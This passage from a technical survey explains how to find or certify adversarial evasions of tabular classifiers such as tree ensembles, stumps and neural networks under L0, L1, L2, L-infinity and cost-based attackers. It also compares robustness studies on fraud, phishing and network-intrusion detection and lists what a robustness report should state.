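| A | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| A and B | 0 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 5 | 7 | 10 |

For the last entry, the analyst compares two options. Leaving out C gives 7, from the row above. Buying C gives 5 and leaves a budget of 5, for which the row above gives another 5, so the total is 10.

The table has one row per change and one column per whole-number budget, so the running time is pseudo-polynomial, meaning that it grows with the budget measured in its smallest unit. The method is fast when prices are coarse. In the fraud experiment by Kireev and colleagues, every price is a multiple of $0.10, so a $30 budget needs only 300 steps. If a feature has several thresholds, the attacker can change it in several ways, and the program picks at most one.

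### Rounding without missing an attack

L1 distances are rarely whole numbers, so the analyst has to round them. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* points out that rounding costs down and the budget up can cause false alarms but never a missed attack.

Suppose the analyst measures the costs above in steps of 2. A costs 3 steps, B and C cost 2.5 steps each, and the budget is 5 steps. If the analyst rounds B and C down to 2, A and B together appear to fit the budget and lower the score by 12. The analyst then could not certify the input when the required reduction is 11, even though the best real attack lowers the score by only 10. Rounding up to 3 would be worse, because only one change would then fit the budget and the analyst would miss the successful attack when the required reduction is 9.

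Wang and colleagues build this caution into their program for stumps. They divide the budget into steps of size ν and calculate

D(aν, j + 1) = min over b of [ D((a − b + 1)ν, j) + C(bν, j + 1) ],

where b runs from 1 to a. D(aν, j) is a lower bound on the score from the first j features when the attacker has a budget of aν, and C(bν, j) is the lowest score that feature j can contribute if it moves by less than bν.

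The two allowances add up to (a + 1)ν, one step more than the attacker has, to cover the rounding. With ν = 0.1 and a budget of 1, an attacker might spend 0.37 on one feature and 0.63 on the others, which round up to 0.4 and 0.7, a total of 1.1. Each feature can add another such step, so the bound is looser when many features matter. A finer grid tightens the bound but takes more computation.

In tests on five datasets with 20 stumps each, the rounded program's error under L1 attack was at most 0.1 percentage points above the exact figure. On the two tabular datasets, breast cancer and diabetes, the figures were identical. The program was 40 to 120 times faster than the exact method.

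### Training ensembles that are easier to check

The defender can also train a classifier that makes the search easier. One example is the large-spread ensemble from *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, in which different trees' thresholds for the same feature lie more than 2k apart, where k is the attacker's budget. (For an L0 attacker, the condition requires that trees share no features.) The attacker can then use each feature against only one tree, so an attack on the ensemble splits into separate attacks on individual trees.

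Checking an input against an L-infinity attacker, who can attack every tree at once, takes time proportional to the number of nodes. An L1 or L2 attacker has to divide the budget among the trees, choosing at most one leaf in each. This is a knapsack problem again, and dynamic programming solves it in pseudo-polynomial time once the distances to the leaves are scaled to whole numbers. Keeping three decimals turns an L1 budget of 0.3 into 300 steps.

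The paper proves that the L1 case is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every NP-complete problem, using the subset sum problem. That problem asks whether some of a list of whole numbers add up to exactly G. Each number s becomes a stump that costs just under s to cross and changes the score by s. With a budget of G and a required score change of G, the numbers chosen by a successful attack must add up to exactly G.

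*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* also claims NP-hardness for L0, but the proof is doubtful. It creates s features for each number s, so a 30-digit number would need about 10³⁰ features, and the construction isn't polynomial. The paper's own algorithm for L0 also runs in polynomial time. It goes through the leaves once for each possible budget, and the budget never needs to exceed the number of features, so its running time is at most proportional to leaves times features. If changing some features uses more of the budget than changing others, the knapsack argument applies and the problem is NP-hard again.

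To train these ensembles, the paper modifies LightGBM, a widely used implementation of boosted trees. Once a tree uses a threshold on a feature, later trees may not use thresholds too close to it on that feature. This can leave later trees with few possible splits, and training may stop early. The paper reports that the resulting models are accurate enough for practical use, and that checking them is up to 100 times faster than checking ordinary ensembles with existing tools.

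### Exact answers for ordinary tree ensembles

For tree ensembles without such restrictions, Kantchelian and colleagues write the search as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. A general-purpose solver then finds the lowest-cost evasion.

The program has a yes/no variable for every distinct test in the ensemble. Suppose a feature has the value 3, and the trees compare it with thresholds of 2 and 5. Let q₁ be 1 if the new value is below 2, and q₂ be 1 if it is below 5. Any value below 2 is also below 5, so the program requires q₁ ≤ q₂. The L1 cost of changing the feature is then

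2 − 2q₂ + q₁.

The L1 cost is 0 if the value stays between 2 and 5, 2 if it rises to 5, and 1 if it falls to 2. The program adds a tiny extra amount to get strictly below 2. The L0 cost is 1 − q₂ + q₁.

Each leaf also has a variable that shows whether the input reaches it. The program links these variables to the tests and requires exactly one active leaf per tree. Another inequality requires the total score to be on the wrong side of the threshold. The analyst can also add rules that keep the row feasible, such as requiring exactly one column of a one-hot feature to equal 1.

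Kantchelian and colleagues use norms and weighted L0 costs, but the construction works for any cost that is a sum over features. For example, if interval rules assign a cost of 8 to raising a feature to 5 and a cost of 5 to lowering it below 2, the cost for that feature is 8 − 8q₂ + 5q₁. The analyst only has to calculate beforehand the minimum cost of reaching each interval between thresholds.

An analyst with a fixed budget K can search for any attack whose total cost is at most K. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) notes that this can be much easier than finding the smallest attack.

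Solving time varies a lot. Kantchelian and colleagues trained a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 6 on L0 attacks, and the solver had not finished its search against that model after a day on a six-core processor. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar program to look instead for places where a small steady increase in one feature makes the output jump and then jump back. Its tool finished within about 1.5 hours for most models with up to 1,000 trees of depth 8. This suggests that solvers can handle large ensembles, but it doesn't show how long a search with a cost budget would take.

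These solvers keep a proven lower bound on the cost as they search. If that bound rises above K, the input is certified, and the analyst can stop before the run finishes.

Wang and colleagues offer a faster bound for tree ensembles. They divide the trees into small groups and list the combinations of leaves that a single input within the budget could reach in each group. They then add up the worst result from each group. This overstates the attacker's power, since the worst results may require different inputs, each of which can use the full budget.

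The method has to check every combination of leaves against the total budget. Suppose one leaf requires raising feature 1 by 0.6 and another requires raising feature 2 by 0.6, and their boxes overlap. An L1 attacker with a budget of 1 can reach either leaf but not both, because reaching both requires a total change of 1.2. An L-infinity attacker with the same budget can reach both.

On ensembles of 20 trees, this bound gave the same error under L1 attack as the exact program on four of five datasets, and 8.8 instead of 8.6 percent on the fifth. It was about 2 to 8 times faster.

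### Searching one change at a time

Exact methods need the classifier's internal structure and may take too long. For L0, Kantchelian and colleagues offer a faster method, coordinate descent, which repeatedly makes the single-feature change that moves the score furthest, until the prediction flips. Testing every possible change separately would be slow, so they go through each tree once and skip any branch that would require changing a second feature. The method was fast enough to create more than 11 million attacked images during training.

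For attacks with prices, Kireev and colleagues search a graph in which each node is a feasible row and each edge changes one feature. They choose the next step by

(change in the classifier's score) / (cost of the step),

and keep only the best candidate. The search needs only the classifier's scores, so it works on any model. It can use any cost that is a sum over features, but numeric features have to take values from a grid, and a coarse grid may omit the cheapest evasion.

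On TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, the search found more evasions at lower cost than a version of PGD that Kireev and colleagues had adapted to the same costs. They also compared it with uniform-cost search, which examines rows in order of increasing cost and therefore finds the cheapest evasion on the grid. On average, the greedy attacks cost 1.03 times the minimum against TabNet and 1.80 times across all models. The median ratio was 1, so at least half the attacks were optimal, but some cost more than 100 times the minimum. Such an attack will usually exceed a fixed budget, and the row will count as robust even though a cheap evasion exists.

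Keeping several candidates can help. In the example with changes A, B and C, a search that keeps two candidates would try B after A fails, and then find C. In the fraud and Twitter experiments, keeping 10 or 100 candidates didn't raise the success rate by even one percentage point, so one candidate was enough there.

Both methods can also miss changes that work only together. Suppose a detector lowers its score only if the payment is below €100 and comes from a known device. Neither change lowers the score alone, so testing one change at a time shows no benefit from either. Uniform-cost search would still find the pair.

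When an attacker can change only a few categorical features, the analyst may be able to find the worst attack by testing every combination within the budget. For example, a fraudster choosing among 4 card types, 60 email domains and 3 devices has at most 720 combinations to test.

### Exhaustive search and program analysis for rules

For interval rules, an exhaustive search needs only one representative for each reachable combination of intervals, because values between two neighboring thresholds lead to the same prediction. The number of combinations still grows quickly. In tests by Calzavara and colleagues on a census tree, each budget increase of 20 roughly tripled the running time, and a budget of 100 took more than 12 hours.

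They therefore built TreeCert, which translates the tree and the attacker into a computer program and analyzes what that program could do. Instead of running each attack, TreeCert derives inequalities that hold for all of them. Take the earlier rules r1, which lowers feature 1 by up to 1 at cost 5, and r2, which raises feature 2 by up to 1 at cost 4. If the attacker uses them n₁ and n₂ times, then

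x₁ − n₁ ≤ x′₁ ≤ x₁, x₂ ≤ x′₂ ≤ x₂ + n₂, and 5n₁ + 4n₂ ≤ 10.

Suppose the row is (6, 8), and the tree changes its prediction if feature 1 is at most 5 and feature 2 is at most 10. Feature 2 can't exceed 10, since that would take a third use of r2 and cost 12. Feature 1 can fall to 5 with one use of r1. TreeCert therefore reports that an attack may succeed, and in this case an attack does succeed.

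TreeCert never misses an attack, but it can report one that doesn't exist. For example, these inequalities ignore the preconditions, so they allow feature 2 to rise from 4 to 6 even though r2 applies only from 5 upwards. Calzavara and colleagues measured the effect by comparing TreeCert with exhaustive search. The table shows the results at the largest budget tested on each dataset.

| Dataset | Error without attack | Error under attack, exact | Error under attack, TreeCert |
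|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 14% | 20% | 21% |
| House prices | 10% | 18% | 19% |
| Wine quality | 24% | 38% | 40% |

In tests on single trees, TreeCert always finished in less than an hour, and its running time barely changed with the budget. Calzavara and colleagues describe an extension to ensembles but did not test it.

TreeCert's method can also model attackers that a list of rules can't describe, because the attacker can be any program. For example, a modeler could write one action that replaces a card and updates all its attributes together. It is an open question how precise the analysis would be for such an attacker.

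### Newer checkers for neural networks

Recent L0 checkers mostly target image networks. An attacker who can change 5 of an image's 784 pixels has about 2.4 trillion sets of pixels to choose from. A table with 20 features has only 15,504 sets of five, so an analyst may be able to check each set separately, with a box constraint on those five features and the others fixed.

For images, the checkers test large sets of features that each contain many smaller sets. If no change to features 1, 3 and 7 evades the classifier, then the pairs (1, 3), (1, 7) and (3, 7) are all safe too. CoVerD, the checker that Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen made faster with their exact bound, works this way and splits a set only when it can't prove the whole set safe.

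*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement that one set contain every changed pixel. It can require, for instance, that at least two of five changes fall within a given set and leave the other three free. If the resulting bound is too loose, it splits the case further, and it uses an integer program for cases it can't split. With five changed pixels, FocusBranch verified 87.2 percent of candidate images on fully connected networks, compared with 42.5 percent for the strongest earlier method, which combines CoVerD with Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's bound. On convolutional networks, the figures were 85.9 and 61.4 percent.

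Deng and colleagues did not test their method on tabular data. It counts all the colour values of a pixel as one change, and an analyst could probably group one-hot columns in the same way. The method would then also cover inputs with fractional category values, which could cause false alarms but would not cause it to miss a real attack.

### What to conclude when the search finds nothing

A failed attack does not prove that no evasion exists, because the search may have missed one, as the greedy search did in the example with A, B and C. A sound but approximate checker does not miss evasions, but it may report one that does not exist.

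| Situation | Method | Result if it finds no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Single tree, cost is a sum over features | Check every leaf | Certificate |
| Stump ensemble, plain L0 | Add up the k largest reductions | Certificate |
| Stump ensemble, unequal prices or L1 | Dynamic programming, with costs rounded down | Certificate |
| Ordinary tree ensemble | Integer program | Certificate, if the solver finishes or its lower bound exceeds K |
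| Few categorical features, any model | Test every combination | Certificate |
| Single tree, interval rules, large budget | Program analysis | Certificate |
| Tree ensemble, L0, many rows to attack | Coordinate descent | No conclusion |
| Any model, general prices | Greedy graph search | No conclusion |

An analyst can combine the methods by running a greedy search on every row first, since any evasion it finds within the budget proves that the row is not robust. The slower exact method then has to examine only the remaining rows. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 test rows right. The greedy search finds evasions for 20 of these, and the exact method certifies 60 as robust but runs out of time on the other 10. The robust accuracy is then between 60 and 70 percent, and reporting 70 percent would treat the 10 unresolved rows as safe.

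## Judging a robustness claim made under a different attacker

A certificate proves that no input in one perturbation set evades the classifier, so it also covers every subset of that set. A reader can apply it to a different attacker only if every altered input that attacker can reach lies inside the certified set. The certificate doesn't rule out evasion by inputs outside the set.

A successful attack is easier to reuse, because the reader can calculate what the altered row would cost their own attacker. In the earlier example with four features, the smallest L-infinity attack moves each feature by 0.4, which gives an L1 distance of 1.6. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 could use the same attack. An attacker with a budget of 1.5 could not, but could still evade the detector with another attack whose L1 distance is 1. An attack that exceeds the budget of the reader's attacker therefore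 doesn't show whether that attacker can evade the detector.

### Converting between L1, L2 and L-infinity

The largest change in a perturbation is one of the changes that L1 adds up, so the L-infinity distance is never greater than the L1 distance. The L1 distance is in turn at most d times the largest change, where d is the number of features the attacker can change. L2 fits in between:

‖delta‖∞ ≤ ‖delta‖₂ ≤ ‖delta‖₁ ≤ √d · ‖delta‖₂ ≤ d · ‖delta‖∞.

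The table shows how large a budget a certificate of radius r covers for each attacker.

| Certificate of radius r | L1 attacker | L2 attacker | L-infinity attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | r | r / √d | r / d |
| L2 | r | r | r / √d |
| L-infinity | r | r | r |

With 30 changeable features, an L-infinity certificate of radius 1 covers an L1 attacker with a budget of 1, because that attacker cannot move any feature by more than 1. An L1 certificate of the same radius covers an L-infinity attacker only up to a budget of 1/30, or about 0.033. Moving all 30 features by 0.05, for example, gives an L1 distance of 1.5, which is outside the certified radius. If the attacker can change only 5 of the 30 features, the L1 certificate covers an L-infinity budget of up to 1/5.

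The same inequalities bound robust accuracy. With 30 features, robust accuracy under an L1 budget of 0.3 is at least as high as under an L-infinity budget of 0.3, and at most as high as under an L-infinity budget of 0.01. If those two L-infinity figures are 62 and 94 percent, the L1 figure lies between them, a range that may be too wide to be useful. If both figures come from a heuristic search, only the upper bound holds, because the true L-infinity figure at 0.3 may be below 62 percent.

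These conversions assume that both attackers measure the features in the same units. They also show that a budget means little without its norm. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* uses a budget of 0.5 on several tables, including loan applications with 28 features and intensive-care patients with 186. If 0.5 is an L2 distance and every feature is numeric, the attacker can move one feature by 0.5 in either table, or move all features equally by at most 0.094 each in the loan table and 0.037 each in the patient table.

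### Converting to and from L0

An L1 or L-infinity certificate covers an L0 attacker with a budget of 1 only if its radius is at least as large as the widest feature range. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, changing k features gives an L1 distance of at most k, so an L1 certificate of radius k covers an L0 budget of k. An L-infinity certificate would need a radius of 1, which requires the classifier to give the same prediction for all values of the changeable features. If feature values are unbounded, neither kind of certificate covers an L0 attacker at any radius.

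An L0 certificate usually doesn't convert to an L1 certificate either. A certificate for k changes doesn't cover an L1 attacker who can change continuous features, even with a tiny budget, because the attacker can divide that budget among k + 1 features. But if all the features are whole numbers, each change uses at least 1 unit of the L1 budget, so an L0 certificate for two changes covers every L1 budget below 3.

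### Converting to a budget in euros or a list of rules

The same check works for any cost function. A certificate covers every budget smaller than the minimum cost of moving an input out of the certified set.

Suppose a vendor certifies a bot detector's prediction as long as the device stays the same and no numeric feature moves by more than a tenth of its range. The follower count ranges over 5,000 and the account age over 60 months. At the prices from the earlier bot example, the operator has three ways out of the certified set:

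| Way out | Cost |
|---|---|
| Change the follower count by more than 500 | Just over €5 |
| Change the account age by more than 6 months | Just over €12 |
| Switch the device | €20 |

The certificate covers a budget of €5, but not the earlier budget of €30, which was enough for the operator to leave the set in any of the three ways.

For interval rules, the reader can compare the certificate with the farthest points the attacker can reach. In the earlier example, an attacker with a budget of 10 starts from (3, 6) and can reach (1, 6), (2, 7) and (3, 8), but nothing farther out. All three are at an L1 distance of 2, so an L1 or L-infinity certificate of radius 2 covers this attacker. An L0 certificate for one changed feature does not, because reaching (2, 7) changes both features.

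### When training and testing use different attackers

These conversions apply to certificates. A model trained against one attacker may have no certificate, and the training can raise or lower its resistance to other attackers.

Chen and colleagues trained their Twitter models against attackers with a separate limit on the change to each feature, but tested them by the total cost of evasion. The limits form a box around each row. For their model M2, they were 0.12, 0.06 and 0.03 for changes priced at 1, 2 and 4 per unit. Moving any one feature to its limit therefore costs 0.12, so the box contains every attack with a budget of 0.12. If M2 were robust throughout the box on every row, every evasion would cost more than 0.12. The average cost was 0.106, so M2 was not robust throughout the box on at least some rows. Chen and colleagues also report better robustness under plain L1 and L2 distances.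 An improvement makes sense because the boxes include many of the attacks in these tests. However, larger boxes of the same proportions gave smaller gains in evasion cost.

Training on attacks under one norm can also make a model easier to evade under other norms, as it did for the boosted trees that Kantchelian and colleagues trained on 28-pixel L0 attacks against handwritten digits. Suppose an attacker must cross one threshold at a distance of 0.5 before training, and five thresholds on five different features, each at a distance of 0.05, after it. The attacker now has to change five features instead of one, but the total change falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

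| Detector | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, 0.5 away | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Five thresholds, 0.05 away | 5 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The L0 cost rises from 1 to 5, while the other three costs fall. Training against an L0 attacker rewards a model for relying on more features but not for keeping its thresholds far from the data. This may have happened with the digits.

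Training against L-infinity attacks can leave a model no more robust to L0 attacks. For example, two of the stump ensembles that Wang and colleagues tested failed on nearly every row once the attacker could change a single feature by any amount. A small L-infinity set contains no large changes, so the training did not optimize the model to withstand them.

L-infinity training can also be stricter than an L1 defender needs. If features run from 0 to 1, covering an L1 budget of 1 with an L-infinity certificate means certifying that the prediction is the same for every possible row. Only a classifier that ignores the changeable features can do that. A useful classifier might still withstand an L1 budget of 1, which allows one full-range change or several smaller ones with the same total. This is a reason to train against the L1 attacker directly, and Wang and colleagues developed a certified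 training method for general Lp norms.

Defences do better when the test uses the same kind of attack as training but with a larger budget. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* trains with a budget of 0.3 and attacks with 0.5. On the loan data, adversarial training raised the robust accuracy of STG, the strongest specialised neural network, from 52.6 to 81.5 percent. The two foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, started at 8.5 and 10.2 percent. Replacing part of a foundation model's context with attacked rows, without changing its weights, raised robust accuracy on this dataset from 9.9 to as much as 41.2 percent.

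The study counts only rows whose true class is positive, so these percentages are not robust accuracies in the usual sense. It also describes an attacker who wants the positive label, but such an attacker would have no reason to alter these rows. Comparing these figures with others therefore requires knowing what "positive" means in each dataset.

A classifier that is robust to one search algorithm may not be robust to another, even with the same norm and budget. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* attacked XGBoost on phishing data with two algorithms that need only the model's outputs. ZOO estimates how the score changes when a feature moves slightly, while Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that help the attack. The study's robustness index, the average accuracy over L-infinity budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations, was 0.980 under ZOO but 0.362 under Square Attack.

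ZOO fails because a tree's score usually stays the same until a feature crosses a threshold, so a slight change doesn't show which way to move. Ten times as many search steps made no difference on the phishing data. Across four datasets and five repeated runs, the average gap between the two results for XGBoost ranged from 0.534 to 0.575. Testing with ZOO alone would have made a fragile model look almost perfectly robust.

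The same study then retrained its models on rows altered by Square Attack. XGBoost's index on the phishing data roughly doubled under Square Attack but fell from 0.977 to 0.928 under ZOO. On UNSW-NB15, a network-traffic dataset, XGBoost's index rose by 0.075 under Square Attack, by 0.045 under ZOO and by 0.081 under a third algorithm that uses only the predicted class. The random forest was already fairly robust on the phishing data, and the training lowered its index under Square Attack by 0.049. The study suggests the training attacks were too strong for this model. A reader with access to a model can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing it with their own attacker.

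### Whether L0 and L1 are the usual choices

The evidence doesn't support the common claim that L0 and L1 are the usual choices for tabular data, so a reader can't use that claim to guess the norm behind a robustness figure.

The largest survey is *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, which covers 53 studies with 61 attacks. It reports that 34 of the studies used Lp norms as an attack objective and that 12 gave Lp statistics for the altered rows, but it doesn't count the norms separately. A rough count is possible for 13 attacks that the review traces back to attacks on image classifiers:

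| Original image attack | Its usual norm | Tabular adaptations |
|---|---|---|
| PGD and iterative FGSM | L-infinity | 6 |
| C&W and DeepFool | L2 | 5 |
| JSMA, which changes a few influential features | L0 | 2 |

None of the 13 is adapted from an L1 attack. This is only indirect evidence, because researchers can change the norm when they adapt an attack. For example, CaFA and the gradient part of Constrained Adaptive Attack are both adapted from PGD, but CaFA is also designed to change few features, and Simonetto and colleagues use an L2 budget for Constrained Adaptive Attack. The count excludes the other 48 attacks.

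The review also leaves out papers that deal mainly with defenses, so it covers little of the work on robust trees and certificates, where cost budgets and L0 are easier to find. The next table adds some of that work and gives the reason for each choice.

| Work | Attacker | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Box with limits based on cost categories | Some features cost more to change than others |
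| Calzavara and colleagues, *TREANT* | Interval rules with a total budget | Norms don't easily handle one-way, fixed or categorical features |
| Hammoudeh and Lowd | L0 | Features differ in type and scale |
| Kireev and colleagues | Total cost, with a weighted L1 cost in training | Attackers pay for changes |
| Simonetto and colleagues, *Constrained Adaptive Attack* | L2, budget 0.5 | L2 suits both numerical and categorical features |
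| *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* | L-infinity, up to 0.3 standard deviations | Tests the classifier's boundaries with fairly small changes |
| Zaro | L-infinity on 42 features | Up to a limit of 0.2, a typical feature at most roughly doubles, which an attacker could plausibly achieve |

TabularBench, a 2024 benchmark by Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, also measures robustness with Constrained Adaptive Attack and rejects altered rows that violate the data's constraints. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* takes its three datasets from that benchmark and uses the same attack. The paper's reasons for this choice are practical. The attack included the others available at the time and came with datasets and constraints. The paper rejected CaFA because CaFA's mining algorithm can't handle the number of constraints in these datasets.

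The study's formal threat model requires delta to be smaller than 0.5 but doesn't name a norm there, so L2 is only the natural reading. The study says the attacker's budget should be at least as large as the one the defender assumed in training. That is a reason for making the attack budget of 0.5 larger than the training budget of 0.3, but not for choosing either number. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy also co-wrote this study, so the three works aren't three independent arguments for the same attacker.

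According to the review, researchers probably rely on Lp norms because these fit attack methods adapted from images and because no standard alternative exists. Neither reason is about what an attacker can do. L0 and L1 may often be better models of a tabular attacker, but they aren't the default in the attack literature.

The norm is also only part of the threat model, so two results reported under L-infinity can involve very different attackers. Of the 53 studies, 33 kept some features fixed, 38 enforced valid types or ranges, and 28 enforced relationships between features, but only 13 did all three.

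### Two security studies with opposite results

Two studies from 2026 both test random forests and XGBoost on security data with L-infinity limits, and they seem to reach opposite conclusions.

| | *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* | Zaro |
|---|---|---|
| Changeable features | All, each independently | 42 of 82 |
| Largest limit | 0.3 standard deviations | 0.5 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale |
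| Dependencies enforced | None | Order of minimum, mean and maximum; eight formulas in a separate run |
| Figure reported | Average accuracy over budgets up to the limit | Share of attack flows detected, at a false positive rate of about 1% |
| Random forest | 0.18 to 0.79 on four datasets | 99.8% |
| XGBoost | 0.30 to 0.46 on four datasets | 99.3% |

(The figures for *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* come from Square Attack, and those for Zaro from a black-box search at the largest limit.)

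A limit of 0.3 may allow larger changes than a limit of 0.5 when the two are measured on different scales. Suppose a typical flow has 1,000 bytes, but a few very large flows raise the standard deviation to 100,000. A limit of 0.3 standard deviations lets the attacker add or remove 30,000 bytes, which could give the typical flow a negative size. On Zaro's logarithmic scale, changes are proportional to the original value, and a limit of 0.5 lets the attacker multiply a typical feature by about 5. For half of the features, this factor is between 2.4 and 13.

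#### What the low figures support

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* acknowledges that changing features independently can break the dependencies between them. In network data, for example, the number of bytes per packet has physical limits, so an altered row may describe traffic that nobody could send. For UNSW-NB15, the study also replaces each protocol name with a number and lets the attack change that number like any other, so an altered row can have a value between those of two unrelated protocols.

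Similarly, in the phishing data, flipping a yes/no feature takes a move of at least 2 standard deviations, so an attack with a limit of 0.3 can never flip one. But if a tree tests whether the stored value is below 1, lowering it from 1 to 0.9 changes the tree's path, even though no real web page can have the value 0.9. The study describes the 48 phishing features as having two or three possible values. If that is correct for all of them, no attack in this test produces a feasible row. However, the study also mentions features such as the length of the address, which an attacker can change slightly.

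The low figures show that small changes to many test rows can change the models' predictions. They are also good evidence that ZOO is a poor test for XGBoost. They don't show that a phisher or intruder could evade the models, because the study doesn't report how many of the altered rows are feasible.

The figures also don't set a limit on realistic robustness. The paper calls them upper bounds on how difficult a realistic attack would be, but ignoring dependencies makes attacks easier and so lowers the measured robustness. The limited search has the opposite effect, because Square Attack gets only 150 queries per row and may miss evasions. Without knowing which effect is larger, a reader can't tell whether a realistic attacker would do better or worse.

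Accuracy also combines two kinds of error. On a dataset with as many harmless flows as attacks, 50 percent accuracy could mean that the model misses every attack, or that it catches every attack but also flags every harmless flow. A defender who cares about evasion needs the detection rate for attacks alone.

#### What the high figures support

Zaro lets the attacker change the size, number and timing of the packets it sends, along with related totals and rates. The attacker can't change the server's responses, the protocol or the connection's technical settings. The study altered known attack flows from a corrected version of a widely used 2017 dataset.

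The exact solver checked up to 200 flows per attack family in each of five runs. At the largest limit, evasion was impossible for 98.8 to 99.3 percent of flows against the random forest and 99.3 to 99.7 percent against XGBoost, depending on how the unresolved flows are counted. A detection rate above 99 percent on this sample is therefore proven for XGBoost but not for the random forest.

Many of the altered flows were impossible. Zaro checked eight formulas that hold for every original flow, such as bytes per second being total bytes divided by duration. When an attack changed a feature in one of these formulas, the altered flow broke that formula in 74 to 93 percent of cases, averaged over the formulas, depending on the attack and the limit. When the black-box search recalculated these features after every step, the detection rates were 99.7 percent for the random forest and 99.4 percent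 for XGBoost, almost the same as without the recalculation.

Impossible rows matter less here than in the other study. Allowing them can make a claim of vulnerability wrong, but it can't invalidate a proof of robustness, because a proof that nothing in the box evades the model covers every feasible flow in the box. The proof also covers L1 and L2 attackers with a budget of 0.5 on the same features and scale, but not an L0 attacker who moves one of those features further than the limit.

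The frozen features matter more. They include the initial window sizes, which determine how much data each side will accept at the start of a connection. An intruder who controls the sending computer may be able to change that computer's window size. If the trees rely mainly on frozen features, as Zaro suspects, wrongly freezing even one important feature could make the models look much safer than they are. Repeating the exact check with each doubtful feature unfrozen would show whether this is the case.

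The choice of test data also affects the result, because a random split can put flows from the same attack session in both the training and the test data. When Zaro trained on earlier flows and tested on later ones, the lowest detection rate at limits up to 0.2 fell from 99.8 to 98.5 percent for the random forest and to 98.2 percent for XGBoost. Both models remained robust despite the drop.

A model that resists altered versions of known attacks may still miss new kinds of attack. Zaro removed one attack family at a time from the training data and tested the models on the removed family. On average, the random forest detected 76.2 percent of these unfamiliar flows and XGBoost 40.2 percent, although their robustness to altered flows was almost identical. XGBoost detected 10 percent of port scans and 4 percent of attempts to guess passwords. On a second dataset, from 2018, the averages were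 83.3 and 71.0 percent, still well below the robustness figures.

Most of this weakness would not have shown in the ROC AUC. XGBoost averaged 0.966 on the unfamiliar families because it ranked their flows above most harmless traffic, though not above the most suspicious 1 percent, where the alarm threshold was.

The two studies differ in their data, scales, metrics and attackers, so they don't contradict each other. For the same reason, comparing them can't show how much of the gap comes from restricting the attacker to 42 features. Measuring that would require testing the same models on the same rows with and without the restriction.

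### What a robustness report must state

A reader can make these checks only if the report states:

- which rows the attacker alters, and which wrong prediction counts as a success
- which features the attacker can change, and why the others are out of reach
- which ranges and dependencies the attack enforces, and how many altered rows satisfy them
- the units and scale of each feature, and the encoding of categories
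- the cost function and the budget, and whether the budget applies to each input or to all inputs together
- what the attacker knows, and which search method the researchers used, with its limits on queries or time
- how many rows the search evaded, how many it certified and how many it left unresolved
- the accuracy without an attack, the false positive rate, and which rows each percentage includes
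- the attacker assumed in training, if it differs from the one in the test
- how the researchers split the data, and how much the results varied between runs
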